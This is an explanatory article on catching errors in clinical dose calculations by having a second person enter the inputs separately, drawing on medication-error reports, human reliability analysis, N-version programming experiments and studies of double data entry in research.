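# Independent verification of automated clinical dose calculations by separate data entry

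## Dose calculations, where errors enter them, and the kinds of check

For many treatments, the right dose depends on the patient. It depends on body weight for most children's medicines, on kidney function for many adult ones, and on the depth of the tumour in radiotherapy. Software now does most of the arithmetic, applying a formula to values that a person, or more recently an AI model, takes from the patient's record and enters.

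Separate data entry is one way to check a calculated dose. A second person takes each value from where staff first recorded it and enters it again, without seeing the first person's entries or result. If the two results differ, someone finds out why before the patient gets the dose. Having one reviewer read over the finished calculation takes less work. Whether a second entry catches errors that the reviewer misses depends a good deal on where the error came in, so it helps to follow one dose from start to finish.

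### From the scale to the syringe

Suppose a child weighs 11 kg (24 lb) and the doctor orders a drug at 15 mg per kilogram. A nurse reads the scale and writes the weight down. That first written weight is the source record, as a laboratory report is for a blood result. Someone then types the weight into the dosing program as an input. The program multiplies 11 by 15 and returns 165 mg. If the medicine is a liquid with 32 mg in each millilitre, a nurse draws about 5.2 mL into a syringe.

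If someone enters a patient's weight as 24, in pounds, in a field that expects kilograms, the program returns 360 mg and the nurse draws up 11.3 mL. The dose is more than double what it should be, even though the arithmetic is correct.

*A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) describes a 17-month-old girl whose weight of 25 lb was entered as 25 kg by a triage nurse in an emergency department. As a result, she went home on 225 mg of the antibiotic clindamycin three times a day instead of 113 mg. Nobody who treated her noticed the error. Her mother, a medical student, spotted the weight on the discharge papers and rang the hospital the next evening, after the girl had taken four of the larger doses. The girl had mild diarrhoea and recovered. Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) reported that another child got twice the proper dose of acetaminophen because of the same kind of error.

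A weight can be wrong before anyone types it into a dosing program. *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights* (Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger, 2016) reviews 1,291 reports of weight-related errors that Pennsylvania healthcare facilities filed between December 2008 and November 2015. In one case it describes, a nurse weighed a patient twice on a bathroom-style scale, got 62 kg both times, and set a drip of the blood thinner heparin accordingly. The nurse later stood on the scale and discovered that it was off by 10 kg. The second weighing didn't reveal the error because it used the same faulty scale. Guessing a weight is worse than measuring it. In 38 of the 47 reports that gave enough detail to compare an estimated weight with the true one, the estimate was off by more than 10%.

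About 23% of the Pennsylvania reports involved a mix-up of pounds and kilograms. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that collects reports of medication errors, found on its 2025 hospital visits that some scales still let staff switch between the two units and some record systems still accept either. The mix-up can happen even when the scale is metric. In a case described in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, staff weighed a patient in kilograms, the family asked for the figure in pounds, and the pound figure went into the record as kilograms. Stone (2026) notes in *Weighing All Patients in Kilograms*, a position statement for American emergency nurses, that staff also copy old or spoken weights forward without verifying them.

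These error reports can't give an error rate because they leave out correct entries. Hagedorn, Kirkendall and Kouril (2017), in *Assessing frequency and risk of weight entry errors in pediatrics*, searched electronic records for wrong weights and found that dosing errors were rare, and most likely in urgent and emergency care. The Pennsylvania reports do suggest that wrong weights often go uncaught. Three-quarters of the errors reached the patient, though only 11 of the 1,291 caused harm.

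The next point where errors can enter is data entry. A nurse accidentally changed a premature baby's weight from 0.58 kg to 6 kg and corrected it within the same minute, but the pharmacy still prepared the baby's potassium using 6 kg. The baby received roughly ten times the intended dose and needed resuscitation. In another of Bailey and colleagues' cases, a pharmacist typed the patient's weight into the dose field, so the heparin order became 72 units per kilogram per hour instead of 12. An accurate number can also be the wrong input. One patient's kidneys failed after a doctor dosed the antiviral acyclovir on actual body weight, when the infectious disease team wanted ideal body weight. For some drugs, the dose also depends on an estimate of kidney function that itself uses weight, so one wrong weight can distort the dose in two ways.

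Formula errors can spoil a dose even when all the inputs are correct. For a drug that a child takes several times a day, the program in Bokser's account multiplies the daily dose per kilogram by the weight, divides by the number of doses, and rounds to a measurable amount. Without the division, the child would get a full day's dose every time. Patient Safety Solutions' *Medication Dosage Miscalculations* (2020) retells an example with both an input error and a formula error. The weight was in pounds instead of kilograms, and the patient was to take the full daily amount twice a day, so the total came to more than four times the intended dose. The same column gives an error rate of 1 to 3 in 100 for simple arithmetic by hand. Software prevents most of these arithmetic errors, but it can't correct a wrong weight.

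Finally, staff have to deliver the calculated dose to the patient. In one case, someone entered a weight of 1.08 kg into a heparin pump for a patient who weighed 108 kg, and the drug had too little effect. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* suggests that this step deserves more attention than it gets. It reports 17 departures from correct procedure when staff worked out infusion rates or programmed pumps for intermittent infusions, 14 of which had major consequences.

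Radiotherapy follows the same steps under different names. The inputs include the prescribed dose and the treatment depth. Software called a treatment planning system computes the dose and the machine settings that deliver it. These settings include monitor units, which determine how much radiation the machine delivers. Staff or software then transfer the monitor units to the machine, much as a nurse transfers a rate to a pump.

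Software can sometimes flag an implausible weight, such as 24 kg for a toddler. Bokser points out that the 98th percentile for a 17-month-old girl is 12.9 kg, so an alert tied to a growth chart would have fired at 25 kg. But Stone reports that many systems give no warning when the number looks plausible, even if it is in pounds, and 24 kg is a normal weight for a seven-year-old. *Using a computerized provider order entry system*, which describes one hospital's automated dosing program for children, explains that the hospital treated many chronically ill children of very low weight and a growing number of obese ones. Limits narrow enough to catch every unit mix-up would have given prescribers too many warnings about weights that were correct.

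### What each check shares with the first calculation

Some errors will therefore get past the software, and people have to look for them. These checks differ mainly in how much the second calculation reuses from the first, and the table lists them from most reuse to least. Its last two columns cover two versions of the example. In one, the source record correctly reads 24 lb and someone entered it incorrectly; in the other, the record itself reads 24 kg.

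| Check | What it shares with the first calculation | Record reads 24 lb | Record reads 24 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | Person, inputs, method, result | Only if the person rereads the unit | No |
| Read-through review | Inputs, method, result on screen | Only if the reviewer opens the record and reads the unit | No |
| Primed check | Inputs, method, and an answer given in advance | As above, with an expectation to overcome | No |
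| Recalculation from the same inputs | Inputs | No: 24 × 15 is 360 again | No |
| Separate data entry | Source record, method | Yes: 165 mg against 360 mg | No |
| Separate entry with a different method | Source record | Yes | No, if the method uses the recorded weight |

The recalculation row is the most likely to mislead, because recalculation sounds rigorous and does catch a wrong multiplication or a missing division. But a second person who takes the 24 from the screen and redoes the sum still confirms a double dose. Using a different method, such as another program or a printed dose table, adds protection against faults in the formula, but it protects no better against a mistyped weight than separate entry already does. The "yes" for separate entry assumes that the second person does not make the same unit error. That assumption is less safe when both people use a field that accepts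 either unit.

The first three rows are weak because of confirmation bias, which Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998) says usually means seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or expects. A reviewer who has just read "24 kg" on the screen may well open the record, look for a 24, and miss the "lb" beside it. Pharmacy Times' *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* applies the point to checking one's own work, where people see what is most familiar instead of what is there. In a primed check, a second person has the same problem because the first tells or shows them what to expect. In an example from ISMP's *Independent Double Checks*, somebody holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?"

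Why should typing the number again be any better than reading it carefully? Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, offer the clearest answer. They separate comparing two pieces of information from generating a new one. To compare, a person has to read both, and reading the first already suggests what the second ought to be, so that a comparison can never be wholly independent. Generating can be. The second person counts the pills or works out the dose with no knowledge of the first answer, writes the result down, and only then looks at the other one. Separate data entry applies this order of work to the inputs as well as to the sum. A comparison remains at the end, but it is between 165 and 360, which is hard to misread. (Pfeiffer and colleagues would rather drop the phrase "primed check" and have researchers describe what each procedure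 does to limit the bias. The phrase is still in common use.)

They also describe a third activity, the plausibility review, in which a professional judges the information against their own knowledge. It is the only one of the three that can catch an error in the source record. If the record wrongly reads 24 kg, everyone who re-enters that weight correctly gets 360 mg, and their agreement makes the dose look correct. In one case, a physician recorded 160 lb as 160 kg for a patient who needed the clot-dissolving drug alteplase. The pharmacy prepared the dose using that weight, and the nurses verified the dose against the same weight. The patient received about 15.6 mg too much, bled, and needed a breathing tube.

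Bokser's toddler is another such case. The triage nurse made the error when first entering the weight in the electronic record, so a second person working from that record would have entered 25 and got 225 mg. To catch the error, the checker would have had to go back to the scale or the child, or use a method that does not rely on the recorded weight, such as a tape that estimates weight from a child's length. Bokser wonders whether a clinician who had to write out "25 kilograms, or 55 pounds" by hand would have seen that this could not be the weight of the child in the room. That is possible, but it would be a side benefit of entering data, and Pfeiffer and colleagues doubt that people switch easily from matching numbers to thinking critically about them.

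### The trouble with "independent double check"

Guidance and research do not give these checks separate names. The common term is "independent double check", which ISMP uses to mean that two people separately check the important parts of a task without knowing each other's results. In its model case, a pharmacist and then a nurse each recalculate a chemotherapy dose. Its checklist covers whether the calculation is correct and whether the dose suits the patient's weight, but not retrieving the weight again from the source record. A recalculation from a shared wrong input would therefore qualify as an independent double check.

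Other definitions do not require a calculation. In Health PEI's *Performing an Independent Double Check* (2025), from the health authority of Prince Edward Island in Canada, the second person checks the patient's identity, the drug, its concentration, the pump programming and the line. A nurse could check all of these correctly and still approve the 360 mg syringe. NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* recommends an independent second check for calculations, even very simple ones, but describes it as verifying information against the documentation or instruction. In the trial *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), each nurse separately checks the "five rights", which include the right drug and the right dose, but this does not show whether anyone enters a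 number.

Like the documents, staff disagree about double checks. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners thought independence essential to a double check, while three-quarters preferred to do the check together. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* compared 16 hospital trusts in England and found different procedures described as single, double, independent and second checks. Under one trust's policy, the second signature was meant to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but the nurses who were signing thought it covered only the contents of the bag or syringe.

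In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found that only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that studies often count a check as done if a second check was recorded, whatever the second nurse did. On real wards, that nurse has usually heard the answer already. Before using a study's figures, readers therefore need to find out what the second person had seen when they began and whether they entered anything.

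## Why a second entry should catch errors, and when it cannot

Separate data entry ought to work because two people seldom make the same slip on the same calculation. Suppose each of two people gets 1 dose in 100 wrong, and one person's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. Both will go wrong on the same dose about once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01). Even then the comparison will usually expose them, since there are many ways to mistype a weight and two wrong weights seldom give the same wrong dose. An error escapes only when both people arrive at the same wrong answer. If one pair of errors in twenty coincides like this, the proportion of calculations that are wrong and still get through is

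0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005,

or 5 in a million. With no check at all, 10,000 in a million would be wrong. In general, if p is each person's error rate and c is the chance that two errors match, the proportion that escapes is p²c.

These numbers are illustrative, as are the other worked examples below. The 1% is roughly the right size. Experienced inspectors measuring the positions of holes in a steel plate made 9 mistakes in 698 simple calculations, according to a study cited in Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), a guide to estimating how often people err at work. The one in twenty is a guess, and the true figure depends heavily on the kind of error. A person who mistypes 11 might enter 1, 12, 111 or 1.1, but mistaking pounds for kilograms gives only one wrong number, so two people who both do it will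 always agree.

A figure as low as 5 in a million should also raise some suspicion. Swain and Guttmann tell analysts to think again whenever they calculate a very small chance that a worker errs and a checker misses the error. Multiplying the two error rates is correct only if the two people err independently, which Swain and Guttmann call "most unusual".

### Errors that both people make

A random error is a slip, such as a mistyped digit, that a second person is unlikely to repeat. A shared error has a cause that affects both people, such as a wrong weight in the record or a procedure they both misunderstood, so the second person is likely to repeat it.

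Suppose that 20% of the errors in the example are shared, and that the second person always repeats them. Then 0.2% of all calculations stay wrong however carefully the second person works. That is 2,000 in a million. The random errors, now 0.8% for each person, add only about 3 in a million. If s is the proportion of errors that are shared, the total that escapes is

sp + ((1 − s)p)²c,

and unless s is tiny, the first term is nearly all of it.

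Suppose a reviewer reads over the finished calculation instead and misses 34% of all errors, the rate in the 2026 simulation trial of nurses' checks. This leaves 34% × 1% = 0.34% of calculations wrong, compared with 0.2% for separate entry. But separate entry leaves roughly s × 1% wrong, so the reviewer does better once shared errors exceed about a third of the total.

That comparison favors the reviewer, because it assumes that a reviewer will notice a wrong weight on the screen as often as a wrong digit. If the reviewer misses 34% of random errors but 90% of shared ones, separate entry misses fewer errors until shared errors make up about 77% of all errors. The table gives the number of wrong doses left in 100,000 calculations.

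| Shared errors as a proportion of all errors | Separate entry | Reviewer who misses 34% of both kinds | Reviewer who misses 34% of random and 90% of shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | fewer than 1 | 340 | 340 |
| 20% | 200 | 340 | 452 |
| 34% | 340 | 340 | 530 |
| 50% | 500 | 340 | 620 |
| 80% | 800 | 340 | 788 |

So a reviewer outperforms a second entry only by adding something it lacks, such as a plausibility review. The person making the second entry could also do a plausibility review, but the formula does not account for that.

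Radiotherapy has its own words for this distinction. Task Group 114 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, which wrote guidance on second dose calculations, separates random errors from systematic ones. It holds that computerisation has shifted errors from random to systematic. It is easy to see why that might happen. A program does not drop a digit at the end of a long shift, but a wrong value stored in it will distort every dose until someone finds it. (Systematic and shared are not quite the same. A wrong weight in one child's record affects only that child, but for a second entry it counts as shared.)

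The shift weakens the case for separate entry even if shared errors do not increase. Suppose new software removes half of the random errors in the example and none of the shared ones. Random errors fall from 0.8% to 0.4% and shared errors stay at 0.2%, so shared errors are now a third of the total. Separate entry still leaves 0.2% of doses wrong. The reviewer who misses 34% of both kinds now leaves 0.204%. Patients are safer than before, but separate entry has almost no advantage over that reviewer.

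People may also get careless when they know that someone will check their work, which psychologists call social loafing. Swain and Guttmann reply that checking would do more harm than good only if the extra errors outnumbered the ones the checker catches, and they knew of no such case in the work they studied. With a reviewer who misses 34% of errors, the first person's error rate would have to nearly triple for that to happen.

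### How much one person's error predicts the other's

Many errors fall between random slips and mistakes that the second person is certain to repeat. For example, a faint "lb" after a weight might fool the second person half the time. Swain and Guttmann define five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, and give a formula at each level for the chance that the second person fails once the first has failed. In the table, N is the chance that the second person fails when the two people's errors are independent. The last column assumes that the first person also fails 1% of the time.

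| Dependence | Chance that the second fails if the first has failed | With N = 0.01 | Both fail, per 100,000 calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.0595 | 60 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.151 | 151 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Even low dependence makes a joint failure six times as likely. The last column overstates how often errors would escape a comparison of two entries, because two people can both be wrong and still disagree. This happens often when dependence is zero, but less often when a common cause has led both people to the same wrong number.

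*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that each formula is a weighted average of N and certain failure (THERP is the name of the handbook's method). Certain failure gets a weight of 5% at the low level, about 14% at the moderate level and 50% at the high level. This weight works much like s, the proportion of shared errors, so the 20% in the earlier example lies between moderate and high dependence. At high dependence, the reviewer who misses 34% of all errors does better than a second entry.

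Choosing the level of dependence takes judgement. The handbook gives the example of someone who takes their records to a tax preparation firm. If the records include a wrong but believable expense, the firm can't detect it, so dependence is complete. The same is true of a wrong but believable weight in a patient's record. If the customer also fills in a return separately, the customer's arithmetic errors and the firm's are independent. If someone adds up a column and immediately adds it up again in the same order, the second attempt has high dependence on the first. Adding from the bottom up lowers the dependence, but not to zero, because a 3 that looked like an 8 will probably look like an 8 again. After a day's wait, the arithmetic is practically independent, but an ambiguous instruction on the form is still likely to mislead the same person in the same way.

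Swain and Guttmann add that dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time and place, and when two people have similar training, status and responsibilities. Two nurses on one ward who check a dose at the same screen a minute apart meet most of these conditions.

The handbook also describes a check that became completely dependent on the work it was meant to verify. An inspector at an assembly plant was supposed to look up how much torque an assembler should apply, then watch over the assembler's shoulder. By the handbook's estimate, this would catch 90% of errors if done properly. In practice, the inspector asked, "What's the torque supposed to be?" and the assembler told him. The assembler then watched the inspector's face instead of the meter until the inspector said it was fine. Anyone who relied on the written procedure would have underestimated the failure rate tenfold.

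For checkers who follow the procedure, the handbook estimates a miss rate of 10% for routine checks with a written list, 20% for those without one, and 1% for hands-on checks, in which the checker takes a measurement. These estimates fit the idea that producing a new answer is safer than looking over an old one, but they are weak evidence for it because Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. They extrapolated from their own experience and from studies of industrial inspectors, who found 30% to 90% of defects.

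The dependence formulas have a similar problem. According to Yang and Park, the weights had no documented basis, and the handbook itself recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park made preliminary estimates from student operators running a simulated nuclear plant. Across eight pairs of actions, their estimates of the weight on certain failure ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on one or two joint failures among at most 16 students, and all of them concern successive actions by one operator, not two people checking each other. Still, the spread is too wide for the difference between, say, 14% and 20% to mean much.

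### Programs that failed together

In the 1980s, computer scientists ran a much larger test of independence, using programs instead of people. They were studying N-version programming, in which several programmers separately write software to the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. As with separate entry, the appeal is that if the versions fail independently, they should hardly ever fail together.

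Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities write a program for a simple anti-missile system. It had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat. The students had orders not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before it counted as finished. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested version. That last step mattered. Two earlier experiments had treated agreement between two programs as proof that both were right, so they could easily have missed a shared fault. (A hospital that judges double entry by how often the two entries agree would have the same blind spot.)

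Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 127 cases, given their individual failure rates.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true mathematically but not on a computer that rounds. More than one programmer, when testing whether three points lay on a line, forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused any of these faults. The common faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so distance did not prevent shared faults. Experience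 didn't either, since the most experienced real-time programmer's version had several faults in common with other people's.

Copying a weight is far easier than writing a program, and copying errors are probably more random. Dosing is more like programming when the second person has to interpret something. Two people could independently choose actual body weight when the drug calls for ideal body weight, or read a daily dose as a single dose, much as four programmers independently chose cosines.

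The experiment counted a joint failure whenever two programs each got at least one of a case's 241 results wrong. Their answers might still have differed, and a comparison would then have caught the error. A comparison could sometimes reveal even a shared misunderstanding. Two of the programs that omitted the 180-degree case handled the data differently, so the omission caused one to fail 231 times and the other only 37. Comparing the two would have revealed the fault in the other 194 cases. This is a reason for the second person to use a different method as well as enter the data afresh.

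Knight and Leveson's result applied to one problem, and they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts. Some of the method's supporters criticised them anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they answered that they had examined one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. The question is topical again because AI has made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with producing many versions from one specification.

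### When the two entries disagree

A mismatch means that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which. In the simplest case, where each person makes errors in 1% of calculations and none are shared, 10,000 calculations will produce about 199 mismatches. Only the first person is wrong in 99 of them, only the second in another 99, and both are wrong in different ways in the remaining one. So about half the mismatches are false alarms, in which the original dose was right and the checker made the error.

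So when the two figures differ, nobody should assume the checker's is right. Always using the second figure would correct 99 errors and introduce 99 new ones, leaving the error rate unchanged. Deferring to the senior colleague does no better if both people are equally prone to slips. Both have to reread the value in the source record, preferably before they discuss whose figure looks more likely, so that neither is looking for a particular number.

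This step matters more than the rare coincidences in the opening calculation. If one mismatch in twenty ends with the wrong figure, about 10 doses in every 10,000 will be wrong. That is 200 times as many as go undetected because two people made the same random error.

When two entries disagree, a third can break the tie, as in N-version programming. This works well for random errors, but a majority vote can make things worse when the errors are shared. If two nurses misread 24 lb as 24 kg and a third reads the unit correctly, the vote will select the wrong weight and the child will get about twice the correct dose.

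Engineers who run only two programs have mostly chosen to stop the system when the programs disagree, rather than guess which is right. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310's flap and slat control system disconnected itself if its two programs differed by more than a set amount. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. For a dose, the equivalent is to give nothing until someone has resolved the mismatch. The delay is usually easy to accept for a course of antibiotics, but much harder to accept during a resuscitation.

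### How close is close enough

So far, two answers have counted as the same only if they matched exactly. Exact matching is reasonable when two people type the same recorded weight into the same program. It is too strict if one of them rounds a weight of 11.2 kg to 11 kg, because the doses then differ by 3 mg even though neither person has made a mistake worth investigating. Two sound calculation methods may also give slightly different answers. In such cases somebody has to set a tolerance, the largest difference that the check will ignore.

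With a tolerance, an error can escape even when the second person does everything right. If someone enters the 11 kg child's weight as 12 kg, the dose comes out at 180 mg instead of 165 mg, which is 9% too high but within a 10% tolerance. If a tenth of random errors are this small, a 1% error rate would let 1,000 wrong calculations in a million through, compared with 5 in a million under exact matching. A wider tolerance also makes two different wrong answers more likely to match. If one person enters 12 kg and the other 11.5 kg, their doses are only about 4% apart, so even a 5% tolerance would pass a dose that is 9% too high.

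The errors that get through this way are small, unless both people make the same large one. A sensible tolerance would not hide a unit mix-up or a misplaced decimal point that only one person made. Entering a weight 1 kg too high adds 9% to the dose for an 11 kg child but only 1.4% for a 71 kg adult. A 9% error matters most for drugs whose helpful and harmful doses are close together.

Comparing the inputs as well as the doses catches many errors that comparing doses alone would miss. Weights of 11 kg and 12 kg do not match, even if the resulting doses fall within the tolerance. A dose cap can also hide an error. If the program caps a single dose at 1,000 mg, a patient prescribed 15 mg per kilogram gets 1,000 mg whether the weight is entered as 70 kg or 80 kg. The dose is right either way, but the wrong weight would still be there when someone calculated the next drug.

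## Experiments on entering data twice

The case for separate data entry depends on how many errors the two entries share, which has to be measured. The best measurements come from clinical research, where trial staff for decades copied patients' answers and test results from paper forms into databases. To catch mistakes, they often used double data entry, which is the same method as separate data entry but without a dose calculation. Two operators type in the same form, a program lists the fields where they disagree, and someone checks the paper to see which entry is right.

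### Typing again compared with looking again

In *A comparison of error detection rates between the reading aloud method*, Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003) split 560 forms from a Japanese kidney transplant registry at random between two operators, who typed them in once. Of the 104,720 fields, 358 (0.34%) were wrong. To find these errors, the researchers compared re-entry with a method common in Japan, in which one operator reads the typed data aloud while another follows on the original form. They tried each method with the operator who had made the first entry and with a different one. The table gives the detection rates.

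| Check | Same operator | Different operator |
|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| Re-entry | 69.0% | 88.3% |

Both parts of separate data entry helped catch errors. Changing the operator raised the share of errors caught by 19 or 20 percentage points with either method, and retyping the data instead of reading it aloud raised it by 29. Operators who retyped their own forms caught more errors than different operators who checked by reading aloud.

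If the operators' errors had been independent, re-entry by a different person should have missed about one of the 358. It missed about 42. Suppose the second operator repeated all of these. Then about 12% of the errors were shared, which lies between low and moderate dependence on Swain and Guttmann's scale. It is also well below the one-third at which the reviewer in the earlier example drew level with a second entry. For operators who retyped their own forms, the figure is 31%. (The real proportions could be higher, since nobody can count an error that every check missed.)

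Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter 30 data sheets once, enter them once and then check the entries by eye, or enter them twice. Those who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who entered the data twice, and did not do significantly better than those who entered it once without checking.

Each student worked alone, so the visual check was a self-check, and a fresh reader might have found more errors. But the students who entered the data twice had no fresh reader either. They caught errors because they had to produce each value again and a program compared the two entries. This fits Pfeiffer and colleagues' distinction between comparing information and generating it. *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking* (2011) reports the result in its title from a smaller study of 38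 students.

Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) later tested something closer to one person checking another's entries. For *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, they typed in 20 data sheets with deliberate errors and asked 412 students to find and correct the errors. Double entry was again the most accurate method by a wide margin, though the planted errors somewhat overstate its accuracy, because a second person has no particular reason to repeat them. Reading aloud alone was faster than double entry and often much more accurate than reading aloud with a partner, so a second person does not improve every kind of check.

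Whenever students in the double-entry group left an error, the program had flagged a mismatch and they had made the two entries agree without matching the sheet, sometimes by changing a correct value to a wrong one. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving mismatches to a new person. The same mistake could easily happen with a dose, where the quickest way to clear a warning is to change one number to agree with the other.

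### Error rates before and after

Those experiments measured how well people find errors. Other work reports how many errors remain in research databases after data is entered once or twice. *Single vs. Double Data Entry in CAST* (Reynolds-Haertle and McBride, 1992) studied data from a trial of heart drugs. *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms Processing* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) used questionnaires from 200 Danish hip replacement patients. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, published a software vendor's test on a reproductive medicine trial. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from 84 papers.

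| Source | Wrong after one entry | Wrong after two entries |
|---|---|---|
| Reynolds-Haertle and McBride | 0.17% | 0.05% |
| Paulsen and colleagues, tick boxes | 0.037% (8 of 21,608) | 0.005% (1 of 21,608) |
| Paulsen and colleagues, handwritten numbers | 2.02% (2 of 99) | 1.01% (1 of 99) |
| Applied Clinical Trials | 0.41% (950 of 229,152, counting both entries) | 0.06% (13 of 23,628 rechecked) |
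| Garza and colleagues, pooled | 0.29% | 0.14% |

Mays and Mathias (2019), in *Measuring the rate of manual transcription error in outpatient point-of-care testing*, cite 2.02% and 1.01% as the Danish study's error rates for single and double entry. These rates are for handwritten numbers, and they have had more attention than they deserve, because they differ by only one error, which chance could easily produce. The tick-box result is firmer (p = 0.020), although it depends on only nine errors.

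The pooled figures suggest that double entry halves the error rate, a smaller benefit than in the other studies. However, Garza and colleagues mostly compared different databases rather than the same data before and after a second entry, and few of the papers were controlled studies. They also note that the method of counting errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more, which is as large as the difference between the two pooled rates.

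Low error rates after double entry can also mislead. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* gives a final error rate of 0% at all four study sites, down from as much as 2.12%. That 0% counts only the errors that double entry exposed, so it leaves out any that both operators made. Paulsen and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, since they counted a value as correct whenever single entry, double entry and an automatic form reader all agreed. The vendor's staff did better by going back to a sample of the corrected data, but they compared it by hand and may have overlooked some errors.

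### Typing errors in clinics

Clinic staff seem to make more typing errors than research operators. Mays and Mathias studied 60 clinics at two American medical centres where glucose meters sent readings to patients' records automatically, but staff also had to type them in by hand because of a billing problem. In 260 of the 6,930 pairs of results (3.7%), the typed entry differed from the meter's, and in 223 (3.2%) the number itself was wrong. That is nearly ten times the rate per field in the Japanese registry.

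Other studies that Mays and Mathias cite found errors in 3.2% of glucose results typed in hospital, 8.8% of laboratory results in intensive care and 10.2% of vaccination entries in a children's clinic. Staff in the glucose study may have taken less care because they knew that the meter's reading would also appear. Even so, these rates come from staff working with patients, whereas the registry's operators only had to type forms. None of the double-entry experiments tested a second person who was rushed or had to keep stopping for patients.

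Of the 223 wrong numbers, 37 were off by more than 20%, including a reading of 132 mg/dL recorded as 13. The other 186 were within 20% of the true value, so a dose check with a generous tolerance could miss some of them. Clinicians were poor at spotting the large errors. A review of the 74 worst entries, including those with stray letters or symbols, found five cases in which a clinician had copied the wrong value into a note even though the correct one was also in the record. Only one clinician remarked on a discrepancy, writing that 13 was probably a typing error in a patient without symptoms. The review found no harm attributable to a wrong entry.

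In this study, the automatic reading served as a second entry, so no second person was needed. Mays and Mathias therefore prefer to connect instruments directly to the record. They suggest range limits where staff have to type, or double entry if safety requires it.

### Finding and interpreting the value

In research data entry, an operator copies each value from a form into the matching database field. Someone entering data for a dose calculation often has to find the value first, in a record that may hold three weights from different dates. Researchers call this kind of work medical record abstraction. Garza and colleagues put its pooled error rate at 6.57%, more than 20 times the rate for single entry from a form.

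Double entry can expose some of these errors. Goldberg, Niemierko and Turchin (2008), in *Analysis of Data Errors in Clinical Research Databases*, used it on several databases at one academic medical centre and found error rates from 2.3% to 26.9%. The causes included misread source documents as well as typing mistakes. Rates that high can partly reflect whether errors are counted by field or by record. In a survey in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, described in *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry*, an average of 0.7% of the fields about individuals were wrong, but 24% of the individual records contained at least one error. A dose calculation has fewer inputs than a survey form, but an error in any one of them can make the result wrong.

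The closest match to the choice between a second entry and a reviewer is an experiment on extracting results from published trials. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* summarises this experiment, by Buscemi and colleagues, in which either two people extracted the data independently or one person extracted the data and a second verified it. Independent extraction lowered the error rate by 21.7 percentage points compared with verification, but took 49 minutes longer on average. The researchers judged both methods against an extraction verified by an experienced statistician, which may itself have contained errors.

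Double-checking leaves many errors uncorrected when the source is hard to interpret. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which 100 postgraduate students extracted data from published trials. Double-checking reduced the error rate per study from 65% to 45% for drug trials and from 60% to 40% for trials of other treatments, so about two-thirds of the errors remained. People should make far fewer errors when copying a weight from a clearly labelled field, but may not when they have to work out which of several weights a protocol requires.

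In the form-copying studies, copying a wrong value from the form counted as a correct entry, and operators did not have to choose a dosing formula. The 88% detection rate in the Japanese registry therefore applies only to copying errors, and the rate for all dosing errors would be lower.

### Entering everything, or only a sample

Double entry took Kawado and colleagues 74.8 hours, compared with 57.9 hours for reading aloud. Reynolds-Haertle and McBride found that it lengthened data entry by 37%, but thought the accuracy was worth the extra time. According to *Human resource requirements for quality-assured electronic data capture*, staff who computerised tuberculosis registers needed about 118 person-hours to enter 1,000 records twice and correct them, or about seven minutes a record.

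Whether a second entry is worth the time depends on how many errors the first one contains. At one of the West African sites, a second entry of 1.4 million values found 212 errors, or one in about 6,800. At another site, second entry found an error in one of every 47 values. Nobody could have known which site had the higher error rate without checking some of the data.

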